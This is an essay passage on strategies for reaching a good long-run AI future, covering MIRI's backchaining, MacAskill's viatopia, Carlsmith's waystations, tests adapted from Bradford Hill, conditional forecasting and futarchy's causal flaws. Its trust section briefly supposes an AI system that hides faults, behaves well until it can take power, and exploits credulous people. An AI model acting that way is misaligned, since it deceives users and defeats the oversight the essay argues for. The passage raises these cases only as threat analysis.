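MIRI (2017) described a similar method, which it called backchaining, in a fundraising post. The planner names an outcome, asks for the most likely way it could happen, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching something people can do today. The table condenses MIRI's chain from eight steps to five. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

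| What has to happen | Who could do it | How it helps with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| People work out what the best long-run future is and bring it about | Humanity, later | (This is the goal) |
| Somebody uses a new technology to end the period of acute danger | Whoever has the technology | People no longer have to make permanent decisions in a hurry |
| A project builds aligned AGI with only the abilities it needs for this | An AI developer | The AGI does the science and engineering |
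| A careful project gets a large lead and understands its own system | Nobody in 2017 | The project has time for safety work and can check its assumptions |
| Researchers steer the field towards designs that people can understand | MIRI and others, in 2017 | Developers can explain what their systems are doing |

MIRI chose to work on the bottom row. For the row above, its conditions for a project included tight security, trustworthy leadership and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It admitted that no existing project met all its conditions, though it saw ways that projects might come to meet them. This left a gap, because the plan described how the step could work but no project was ready to carry it out. The second row has a gap too, because the post says several future technologies could end the danger but doesn't name one.

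A weak link reduces the value of work on every other link. Suppose that each row has a probability of 0.8, given that everything below it has happened. Research that raises the bottom row's probability by 10 percentage points then raises the chance that the whole chain holds by about 4 points. If the probability that a careful project takes the lead is instead only 0.1, the same research adds about half a point. Raising that weak link by 10 points would still add about 4, so a planner who finds a weak link may do better to work on it.

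A planner would make the error about features by writing "people have merged with AI" in the second row of this chain. The planner could list Neuralink and Merge Labs in the column for who would do it, but would have nothing to put in the last column. Writing "all governments trust one another" would instead leave the column for who would do it empty, since trust would plainly help but nobody is in a position to create it.

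*Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* recommends a related check, in which people describe at least one concrete way their work could lead to the outcome they want. Any story that detailed will probably turn out wrong, but being unable to tell even one is a bad sign.

Asking for the most likely path can also mislead. MIRI says it conditions on good outcomes and looks for their most plausible explanation, so it finds the path that is most common among good futures. Nobody may be able to influence that path, as when alignment turns out to be easy. A planner could also overlook a measure that helps but is rare in good futures, like the emergency shutdown in the earlier worked example. MIRI partly allows for this by saying that less likely paths deserve some resources too.

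A planner can also replace a step in the plan without giving up the goal. MIRI (2024) reported that it had added policy work to its strategy in 2023. Public discussion of extinction risk had grown after the release of ChatGPT, and MIRI now thought governments were more likely to pass laws that would hold back dangerous systems. It still wanted to end the period of acute danger, but it saw a new group of people who might help.

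### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks people know too little about the best future to aim straight for it, so he suggests aiming for a waystation, an intermediate state of the world from which people can reach a good future. People could plan backwards from that state instead. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the term "viatopia" for a society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground to see more before they know which way to go.

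He also rejects what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He expects many huge problems to arrive together during the transition to superintelligence. People will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make the world more secure, and they can't work out which matters more from a list of urgent problems.

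A viatopia helps bring about a good future by definition, so nobody can object that it is only a feature of one. But because it is defined by that effect, the definition leaves open what to build. MacAskill provisionally lists ten properties, and each needs its own argument. The table gives his reasons for thinking they would help, taken from that essay, his interview with Wiblin and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025).

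| Property | Why it might cause later good |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | It is useful whatever people want, and the prospect of it makes sharing power more attractive than gambling for all of it |
| Science and technology | They are useful whatever people want |
| Ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | War could destroy democracies and leave survivors less trusting and open-minded |
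| Ability to gain from trade | People with different moral views could each get much of what they want |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | A catastrophe could kill everyone or do the same damage as a war |
| Many futures still possible | People can put off decisions until they know more |
| People able and willing to reflect on their values | Reaching a near-best future may take decision-makers who doubt their own moral views and want to do what is right |
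| Debate in which better arguments win | People with mistaken values can improve them |
| Decisions that reflect what people value | Common voting methods collect little information, and early choices of method tend to last |
| Stability | Nobody can easily overturn the other conditions |

MacAskill calls the first five properties "societal primary goods", things that would benefit a society whatever future its people wanted. This is a causal argument, but it applies just as well to a society whose rulers want something terrible. A dictatorship could be rich, technologically advanced, peaceful, good at trade and very safe. The first five therefore depend on the other five to direct them towards something good.

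Of those, reflection has one of the better arguments behind it. MacAskill told Wiblin that people tend to improve their values by dealing with others who can disagree with them, and that a ruler with total power would lose this pushback. Stability is harder to assess, because rules that protect good debate could also shield mistakes from criticism. MacAskill's model is the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a way of making decisions that left room for experiment. But the Constitution's drafters also protected slavery, so even a process designed to allow correction can preserve a terrible decision for generations.

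### What Forethought proposes

Some proposals in the 2025 Forethought essay are easier to judge because they name an actor and a mechanism. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless somebody renews them. Countries did something like this when they created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat is only one case, and a government that has grown powerful under temporary rules might refuse to let them expire.

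He also wants to delay the rush for resources in space, since a country or company that seized them first could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. Lawyers drafting a space law or treaty could add a clause requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system. Few people would object now, because hardly anyone expects to use those resources soon. But the clause would help only if states still obeyed it once the resources were within reach.

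Democratic countries other than the United States could build more factories for advanced chips. These factories take a long time to build, so countries that already had them would have bargaining power while AI was advancing quickly. This proposal is more convincing than a general call to distribute power because it specifies something a dominant country would need from others. But it could also intensify the AI race by increasing the world's supply of chips.

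MacAskill gives an argument for concentrating power. Suppose a great future requires getting five issues right, and whoever decides each one has a 50% chance of doing so. If different people decide independently, they get all five right about 3% of the time. If one person decides all five, and is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, the chance is 50%. He still favours spreading power, because he thinks that any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and that people who gain total power are often unusually cruel. The example assumes that getting only four issues right is worth nothing, which makes divided decisions look especially bad.

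He warns that he has not vetted these proposals deeply and that many may be misguided or harmful. They are best read as possible interventions for others to investigate.

### Waystations and theories of victory

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses waystations to plan for the narrower goal of keeping control of AI. Ideally, people would also get the main benefits of superintelligence, an outcome he calls victory, but he would accept giving up some of those benefits if people can't get them safely. His possible waystations include a global pause in AI development, AI systems that do alignment research, and much better methods for seeing what happens inside AI models. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders favour a global pause followed by human enhancement.

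He says a good waystation makes it clear why the rest of the path becomes easier. A pause meets this standard only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. The pause keeps developers from building more powerful AI, while the research increases how powerful an AI they could build safely. Developers can then build stronger systems later without losing control. Without that progress, the world will be in the same position when the pause ends.

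Carlsmith also includes a broad factor called "backdrop capacity", which covers how well a civilization is doing in general, including its abundance, good institutions, education and ability to coordinate. He thinks these improve safety research, risk assessment and restraint in many ways, some indirect. This may well be true, but it is the least specific part of his account, and it could include almost anything people like about good futures. An advocate of abundance would still have to show which safety problem the extra wealth would solve.

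In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Katzke and Bullock (2024) borrow the term "theory of victory" from warfare for a complete plan that combines an endgame, in which AI poses negligible existential risk, with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame should be able to last for hundreds or thousands of years without locking people into a bad future. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It also has to guide people's actions, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify.

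Many bare descriptions of a good future fail these requirements. Katzke and Bullock discuss three candidates that at least come with a way they might work: a moratorium on advanced AI, a single well-controlled AI or agency with the power to keep the world safe, and Buterin's approach of speeding up defensive technology. Writing the endgame down helps people notice requirements they could easily miss if they just pictured a world without dangerous AI. For example, a reader commented under Katzke and Bullock's post that if algorithms keep improving, people may eventually be able to run dangerous AI on a laptop, so a permanent moratorium would have to control personal computers as well as data centres.

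Early plans for controlling nuclear weapons show that even a clear endgame may not be much use. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein advocated a world government. Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to make other countries disarm, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Governments did neither and came to rely on deterrence, which Katzke and Bullock don't count as an endgame because it depends on leaders behaving rationally. The world has avoided nuclear war for eighty years without reaching either endgame. This shows that people can get through a dangerous period without agreeing on where it should end, though not that deterrence is safe in the long run.

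Planners can act before choosing one endgame. If they don't know which plan will work, it is sensible to pursue an objective that serves many plans. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine approaches to powerful AI and finds that almost all of them benefit from better cybersecurity at AI companies. A larger American lead over China, by contrast, is less valuable in approaches that try to preserve an international balance of power.

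Planning backwards can still mistake a feature of good futures for a strategy if an objective appears in every plan only because every planner imagines a well-run world. Cybersecurity is a valid objective because it can help bring about a good future. If thieves can't copy a careful developer's model, the developer can keep its lead while it slows down to make the model safer.

### Practising the end from the start

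Backcasters keep the means separate from the end, but some political movements combine them. Boggs (1977), in *Marxism, Prefigurative Communism, and the Problem of Workers' Control*, called a movement prefigurative if its everyday practice already contains the social relations and ways of making decisions that it ultimately wants. A group working towards a democratic society, for example, would make its own decisions democratically. Boggs traced the tradition from nineteenth-century anarchists through the workers' councils formed around the end of the First World War to the New Left of the 1960s.

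He contrasted it with Lenin's strategy of using a disciplined, centralized party to take power and build socialism afterwards. In his account, these methods undermined that goal. By 1921 the Bolsheviks had destroyed Russia's independent councils, trade unions and factory committees or turned them into bodies that passed on the party's orders.

The proposed mechanism is that taking part in an institution develops people's abilities, motivations and understanding of the world (Raekstad and Gradin 2020, *Prefigurative Politics*). Workers who run a factory council get practice at dividing up tasks and settling disputes, and they come to expect a say in decisions. When the old order falls, they already have the skills and habits to run a democratic one. Workers who have only taken orders would have to learn all this during a crisis, when they are most tempted to let somebody else take charge.

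This argument doesn't mistake a feature for a strategy, because it explains how having the feature early would help produce it later. The evidence for it is mixed. Boggs reports that Russia had more than 140 soviets, or local councils, by March 1917 and about 200 a few months later, and that they did much to mobilize people for the revolution. In Italy in 1920, 600,000 workers occupied more than 200 factories. Ordinary workers could clearly start governing themselves quickly. But the Bolsheviks took over the Russian councils, the Italian movement collapsed in isolation, and many German councils settled for a limited role in managing factories. None stayed independent and democratic long enough to show whether its members' habits could sustain a democratic society.

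These cases also don't prove that Lenin's methods produced his dictatorship. Russia also had a civil war and a small, isolated working class, both of which favoured central control. Boggs thinks the Bolsheviks had started moving towards central control before the civil war, but he has no similar revolution led by a democratic party to compare with Russia's.

The standard objection to prefigurative movements is that they neglect power. People can run one factory as they would like to run the whole country, but the government can still send in the army. Even Boggs, who sympathized with the tradition, wrote that its movements often ignored the state and paid too little attention to organization. He wanted them to combine local democracy with a struggle for state power. OpenAI's board had a similar weakness in 2023, when it could dismiss Altman but couldn't make the staff accept the decision.

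### When a feature is also a means

A feature of a good future can also be a means of reaching it if the feature lasts, people can adopt it in part, and that part already helps. The workers' councils met the last two conditions for a while. People could set one up in a single factory, and it gave them experience and a way to organize. But a council that disappears in two years can't support a democracy ten years later. A temporary measure can still be useful if it produces something lasting, as a pause in AI development would if researchers used it to make progress on alignment.

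Some features of a good future can be introduced gradually. For example, a legislature can add an expiry date to one law, see what happens and then add one to another. Starting small is especially valuable when each step makes the next one easier, as arms agreements can do by building trust. But a permanent end to the danger from superintelligence can't be introduced in small parts.

The part of a good future that people can have now may not help on its own, just as half a bridge is no use for crossing a river. In the two-team race model, one team's restraint did little good unless its rival could see it and believed it would last. Verification therefore makes partial restraint much more useful, and it can start with inspections of a single data centre. Even if no treaty followed, both governments would learn more about which checks work.

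## How to test which way the dependence runs

Inspecting one data centre would give two rival governments real evidence. Most proposals to pursue a feature of good futures don't include a trial like this, so people have to judge the feature's effect in advance. Strategists can't compare many real futures the way the studies of treaties and income compared countries, but they can ask the same questions researchers ask when they can't run experiments.

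Medical researchers have long had this problem, since they cannot make one group of people smoke for thirty years to see what happens. Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, addressed it in his 1965 lecture *The environment and disease*. He said that the decisive question is whether an illness would be "influenced by a change in the environmental feature", which is the question that do(F) expresses.

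Hill suggested nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, its timing, whether more of the cause brings more of the effect, whether a causal link is plausible, whether such a link fits what people already know, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. He said none of the nine could settle the matter alone.

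### Seven tests

The table adapts some of Hill's considerations to features of good futures and adds two that he didn't need.

| Test | What to ask about the feature | Closest match in Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Does it arrive while the outcome is still open? | Timing |
| Forcing | What happens if somebody imposes it while alignment is unsolved? | Experiment |
| Bad futures | How many bad futures also contain it? | Strength |
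| Common cause | Does it still matter among futures that are equally well aligned? | None |
| Partial amounts | Does a little of it help a little? | More cause, more effect |
| Mechanism | By what steps would it lead to a good future? | Plausibility and fit with existing knowledge |
| Availability | Can anyone bring it about without having already succeeded? | None |

The quickest test is timing. A feature that arrives only after the dangerous period has ended can't have helped to end it. But arriving earlier proves little, since Christmas cards come before Christmas without causing it. It can also be hard to tell when the outcome was settled. A country's factories may fall too far behind for it to win a war, yet it may not surrender for another two years. A new weapon introduced during those two years will seem to have come in time to matter.

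The forcing test comes closest to Hill's decisive question. He could look at what happened to workers' health after an employer reduced the dust in a workshop. A strategist has to imagine that a government or company imposes the feature next year, when the usual reasons for it are absent. The strategist also has to specify how they impose it, because a country can get more doctors by training them or by handing out medical degrees. Alignment is unsolved when the feature arrives, but if the feature would help researchers solve it, that counts in the feature's favour. A feature that does harm now might be useful later, so failing this test is mainly a reason not to pursue the feature yet.

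People who have pictured only good futures should also picture some bad ones. If a feature is just as common in the bad ones, it isn't even a sign that things are going well. But this comparison can't show whether a feature helps bring about good futures. In the earlier worked examples, the useless feature occurs in 81% of good futures and 26% of bad ones, while the helpful emergency shutdown occurs in 21% of good futures and 73% of bad ones. Still, finding a feature in a bad future often reveals how it could do harm.

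Holding the common cause fixed exposes the useless feature, because futures with it then do no better than futures without it. But this can also hide a real effect. A doctor who compared only people of equal fitness might conclude that exercise does little for health, because fitness is one of the ways exercise helps. A feature that works by making alignment easier will likewise seem to do nothing if one compares only futures with the same degree of alignment. The comparison may also mislead if there is a second common cause that nobody thought of, such as an unusually competent government.

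Hill was impressed that deaths from lung cancer rose steadily with the number of cigarettes people smoked per day. If a small amount of a feature helps a little, people can try it without committing much and stop if it goes wrong. Yet a steady relationship can also come from a common cause. Smokers with yellower fingers probably have more lung cancer because they smoke more, but cleaning their fingers wouldn't lower their risk. Some measures also do almost nothing until they are complete, just as a bridge is of little use half built.

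An advocate who can explain how a feature would help, and say who would take each step, gives other people something to check. But plausible explanations are easy to invent, and Hill warned that what seems plausible depends on what people know at the time. James Lind found in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but nobody could properly explain this until scientists identified vitamin C in the twentieth century. Lind didn't need a mechanism because he had seen sailors recover. A missing mechanism is a much more serious problem for a strategist, who has no comparable evidence.

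Hill didn't need to ask whether anyone could act on a cause, because employers can remove dust and smokers can give up cigarettes. Wise leaders would help with almost any problem, but nobody can produce them on demand. A feature that people can produce may still not help. One that nobody can produce today may become available later, as an AI treaty might if researchers found reliable ways to verify it. When nobody can produce a feature yet, the next question is what would have to change for somebody to do so.

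### Which answers come from imagination

The forcing, bad-futures and common-cause tests are thought experiments when people apply them to whole futures. Nobody observes the result, so people's conclusions only reflect the assumptions they started with.

Thought experiments can still show that a person's assumptions conflict, or help two people find exactly where they disagree. They work better if people write down their probabilities before calculating anything, and if an opponent of the proposal describes what forcing it would lead to.

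The other four tests also involve some imagination, but people can answer them partly from evidence. They can find out how long something takes to build, whether a small trial of it helped, whether a step in the mechanism has worked elsewhere, and whether anyone has the authority to act.

Counting how many of the seven tests a feature passes would be a mistake, because one convincing story about how forcing the feature would cause a disaster can outweigh six passes. Lucas and McMichael's *Association or causation* reports that one of Hill's closest colleagues called Hill's criteria an "aid to thought", and the tests here are meant the same way.

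### Conditional forecasts

One might avoid relying on a single person's assumptions by asking skilled forecasters for conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if some other event happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, used such forecasts to look for early signs of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

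McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) which events would change their minds about the risk of extinction. They wrote 75 precise questions based on the interviews, then asked forecasters how likely some of these events were and how each would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. A conditional tree is a diagram of the answers that branches on whether each event happens and shows a probability of extinction at the end of each path.

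They ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much the answer to one question would reduce uncertainty about another, on average:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the outcome, q is the probability of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome with and without the event. H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when a probability is 50% and falls to 0 when the answer is certain.

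A feature with no effect on the outcome can score very well. In the earlier worked example, a forecaster's uncertainty about whether the future will be good is 0.85 bits. Learning whether the useless feature occurs reduces it by an average of 22%, to 0.66 bits. In the Institute's study, the best question for experts reduced their uncertainty by 15%, and the best question for superforecasters reduced theirs by 6%.

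An excellent lever, by contrast, can have a VOI of zero. If everyone is certain that no government will try a policy, q is 0 and nobody will learn anything from seeing that it wasn't tried, even if it would have worked extremely well. Ranking policies by VOI would therefore favour those that people already expect some government to adopt, for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

One result shows how much a conditional forecast can differ from a causal effect. Forecasters estimated how the probability of extinction would change if, by 2070, no AI system both performed well on tests of general ability and showed good signs of alignment. On average, experts multiplied their estimates by 1.5, while superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned general AI would probably have no general AI at all. That inference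 is reasonable in a forecast, but a government would not make anyone safer by banning aligned systems and permitting unaligned ones.

Among the questions about 2030, both groups gave the highest score to a warning sign in which AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. Assuming this happened, experts nearly doubled their estimates of the chance of extinction. Superforecasters' estimates rose 13-fold on average, mostly because one person's rose 100-fold. A law against AI systems freezing bank accounts would be worth having to protect account holders. But if the freezes were a symptom of systems that nobody could control, the law would stop the freezes and leave those systems as dangerous as before.

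The researchers did not limit the links to causal ones or ask participants which links were causal. The study also had only eight superforecasters and four to six experts per question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The rankings are therefore tentative even as a guide to what people should watch for.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to test whether language models can find informative questions. A model proposes an event that should bear on a larger question, and the researchers check how much the betting odds on that question move when the event is resolved. Across 293 questions, more capable models generally did better, but the best of the eight tested only narrowly beat choosing moments at random. One of the paper's examples, for a question about a coming US recession, is whether investment in AI data centres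 will level off or fall. A fall in investment might cause a recession, or companies might cut investment because they expect one. The odds could move by the same amount in both cases.

Forecasters can be more useful to planners if they are asked a causal question. One can ask how likely a disaster would be if a government chose a policy by lottery, instead of how likely it is if the government adopts the policy. Because a lottery is random, forecasters can't infer anything from the government's reasons for adopting the policy. The Institute plans something similar for a later stage, in which experts would predict which policies would reduce risk most and what they would cost. Their answers would still be judgements, but they would be about the policies' effects.

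### Markets that bet on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to guide decisions, an idea he calls futarchy. Voters would decide what they want, and traders would bet on which policies would achieve it. In one conditional market, traders might buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a country avoids a major AI accident, with their trades cancelled unless the government orders inspections of AI companies. A second market would trade the same contract but cancel the trades unless the government decides against inspections. The policy with the higher contract price appears to be better.

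In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argues that these prices reflect P(G given F), whereas decision-makers need P(G given do(F)). Dynomight's example is a market on Tesla's share price if the chair of its board fires Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better. But if they had heard rumours that the chair wanted to ruin Musk, they would take his firing as a sign that she might damage the company too, and they would bid less in this market.

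The same thing can happen with inspections. Suppose officials have secret evidence about AI safety, which is worrying in 300 cases out of 1,000 and reassuring in the other 700. They order inspections in 270 of the worrying cases and 70 of the reassuring ones. Inspections raise the country's chance of avoiding an accident from 50% to 70% when the evidence is worrying, and from 90% to 94% when it is reassuring.

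Traders know all these numbers but can't see the evidence. Of the 340 cases with inspections, about 255 avoid an accident, so the first contract is worth 75 cents. Of the 660 cases without inspections, 582 avoid one, so the second is worth 88 cents. A government that followed the prices would cancel inspections, although ordering them in every case would raise the chance of avoiding an accident from 78% to 87%.

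| Which trades count | Price with inspections | Price without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All, and traders can't see the evidence | 75¢ | 88¢ |
| All, and traders know the evidence is worrying | 70¢ | 50¢ |
| All, and traders know the evidence is reassuring | 94¢ | 90¢ |
| Only those where a coin flip made the decision | 87¢ | 78¢ |

Hanson has known about this problem since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he says it arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't contain. He recommends letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and announcing clearly when the decision will happen. The second and third rows show that these remedies work in the example, since both pairs of prices favour inspections. They would be harder to apply where officials have to keep their evidence secret or don't fully understand their own reasons.

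Another possible remedy is to let the market make the decision. Dynomight objects with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and trades on the other are cancelled. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If somebody discovers that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the trader will win, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

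Bolton Bailey tried this on the betting site Manifold, with an announcement of coin B's true nature a day before the market closed. The price of B soon rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article calls the set-up too artificial to discredit futarchy. It also reports a second test, in which traders used markets to choose their moves in rock, paper, scissors and beat a human opponent 4–3. Seven games are too few to show much, since random moves would win such a match half the time.

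In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the price of coin B was badly biased. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then new information came out, and then the price determined the decision. By the time the market closed, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were correct. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, Hanson would run a new market just before each time it could be, with waiting as one of the options.

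*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that traders could create the bias by themselves. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a useless monument to prosperity, an enormous bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that the market approves such things only when the economy is strong, contracts that pay out after approval will be worth more, and the market will approve the statue. The bull would win approval as though it caused prosperity, when it is only a feature of prosperous times. A stimulus package could be rejected because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. The essay shows that such a belief could sustain itself, but its only evidence from a real organization is a set of poorly calibrated markets at Ford, which may have had other problems.

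Cancelled trades also weaken the incentive to be honest. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers seems more likely to finish on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%, so she can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. She does better by pretending that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A.

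Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule can make honesty the best policy for every expert in such a market if the manager always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended this result by proving that payments can make honesty strictly the best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. If the manager is certain not to hire B, nobody will see how B would have done, so no payment can depend on whether a forecast about B was accurate.

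Their solution is to choose partly at random and divide each payment by the chosen option's probability. If an option has a 5% chance, forecasts about it count 20 times as much when it is chosen, which exactly offsets how rarely that happens. The most the organizer might have to pay grows without limit as an option's probability approaches zero. The proof also assumes that experts consider one forecast at a time and don't care which option wins. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the approach to markets in which people buy and sell contracts.

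Randomizing also fixes the inspection market, as the last row of the table shows, because a coin flip doesn't depend on the officials' evidence. But if officials flipped a coin in only 5% of cases and all trades still counted, including those in the other 95%, the prices would be 76 and 88 cents, and the market would still favour the wrong policy.

Hanson suggests that a government instead randomly reject about 5% of the changes it was going to make, which avoids imposing policies that nobody wanted. If the contract without inspections counted only after such random rejections, it would be worth 58 cents, compared with 75 cents for the contract with inspections that went ahead. Those prices correctly show that inspections help in the cases where officials want them.

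However, traders would then have money tied up in bets that hardly ever count, and someone with a stake in the decision could manipulate the price at little risk. In one example from the essay on futarchy, only 1% of decisions are random and the government usually follows the prices. A company that wants a contract could afford to risk about 160 times the contract's value on manipulating the market.

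Markets and lotteries are better suited to smaller decisions that governments make repeatedly and whose results they soon see. No government will decide by lottery whether to build superintelligence, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. But a regulator that can audit only half of the eligible AI companies this year could pick them at random and compare how many safety failures each half has afterwards. It would have to look equally hard for failures in both halves, because auditors will find problems in the audited companies that would otherwise stay hidden.

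### Public trust in AI

Trust is an attitude towards someone or something, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that attitude. The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the aim of building trust in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks. She argues that people shouldn't want more trust in general, since trusting a swindler is a mistake. They should want to trust only those who are honest, competent and reliable. Her subject was professions and public institutions, but the point also applies to AI. It gives a reason to question the argument that companies and governments should build public trust in AI now because people in a good future would probably trust their AI systems.

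| | People trust the system | People distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is trustworthy | They benefit from it | They miss good advice and useful work |
| The system is untrustworthy | They give it power and don't check its work | They limit the harm it can do |

Some trust passes the timing test, because people already rely on AI while the outcome is still open. The deeper trust people imagine in a good future, enough to let AI run a hospital unsupervised, would presumably come after years of good performance, so it looks more like a result of success than a cause.

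Suppose an advertising campaign doubled public trust in AI next year, while alignment was still unsolved. People would hand over more important tasks, check the results less and see less need for regulation. If the systems had hidden faults, these changes would make them more dangerous. Many bad futures also contain plenty of trust. An AI system trying to take power would have an easier time among people who believed whatever it told them, so high trust may not even be a reliable sign that things are going well.

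The likely common cause is trustworthiness, since reliable systems tend to earn trust and also to produce good outcomes. Holding trustworthiness fixed gives a different answer in each row of the table, because more trust helps when the system is trustworthy and does harm otherwise. In the experiments on human-AI teams, for example, a campaign to increase trust would have helped the people judging hotel reviews but could have hurt those identifying birds, who did well partly because they overruled the AI.

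A little trust can be useful if people start with tasks where mistakes do little harm. Someone who lets an AI system plan a holiday may learn what it gets wrong before asking it about a mortgage. But the benefit comes from what the person learns, and it disappears if a good holiday leads them to trust the system with everything.

Trust could also plausibly make AI better. If customers leave companies that mislead them and stay with honest ones, companies have a reason to be honest. This works only if people's trust falls when a company behaves badly. A campaign that kept trust high regardless of how companies behaved would remove their reason to be honest.

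Trust passes the availability test too easily. A company can win trust by giving its system a confident tone and a pleasant voice, without making it more accurate. Well-placed trust is harder to produce, because people need evidence they can understand about which systems deserve it. Companies could start providing that evidence now, before anyone has solved alignment, by publishing their systems' error rates for each kind of task, paying compensation when a system causes a loss, and letting outside auditors check both. However, error rates on ordinary tasks would not reveal a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to take power.

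The case for raising public trust as such is therefore weak, and much weaker than the case for making systems trustworthy and helping people judge them. Researchers could easily test part of the stronger case by showing some randomly chosen people an honest record of an AI system's mistakes, then counting how many of its right and wrong answers they accept. If they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who had not seen it, the record would have improved their judgement. If they accepted more of both, it would only have raised their trust.
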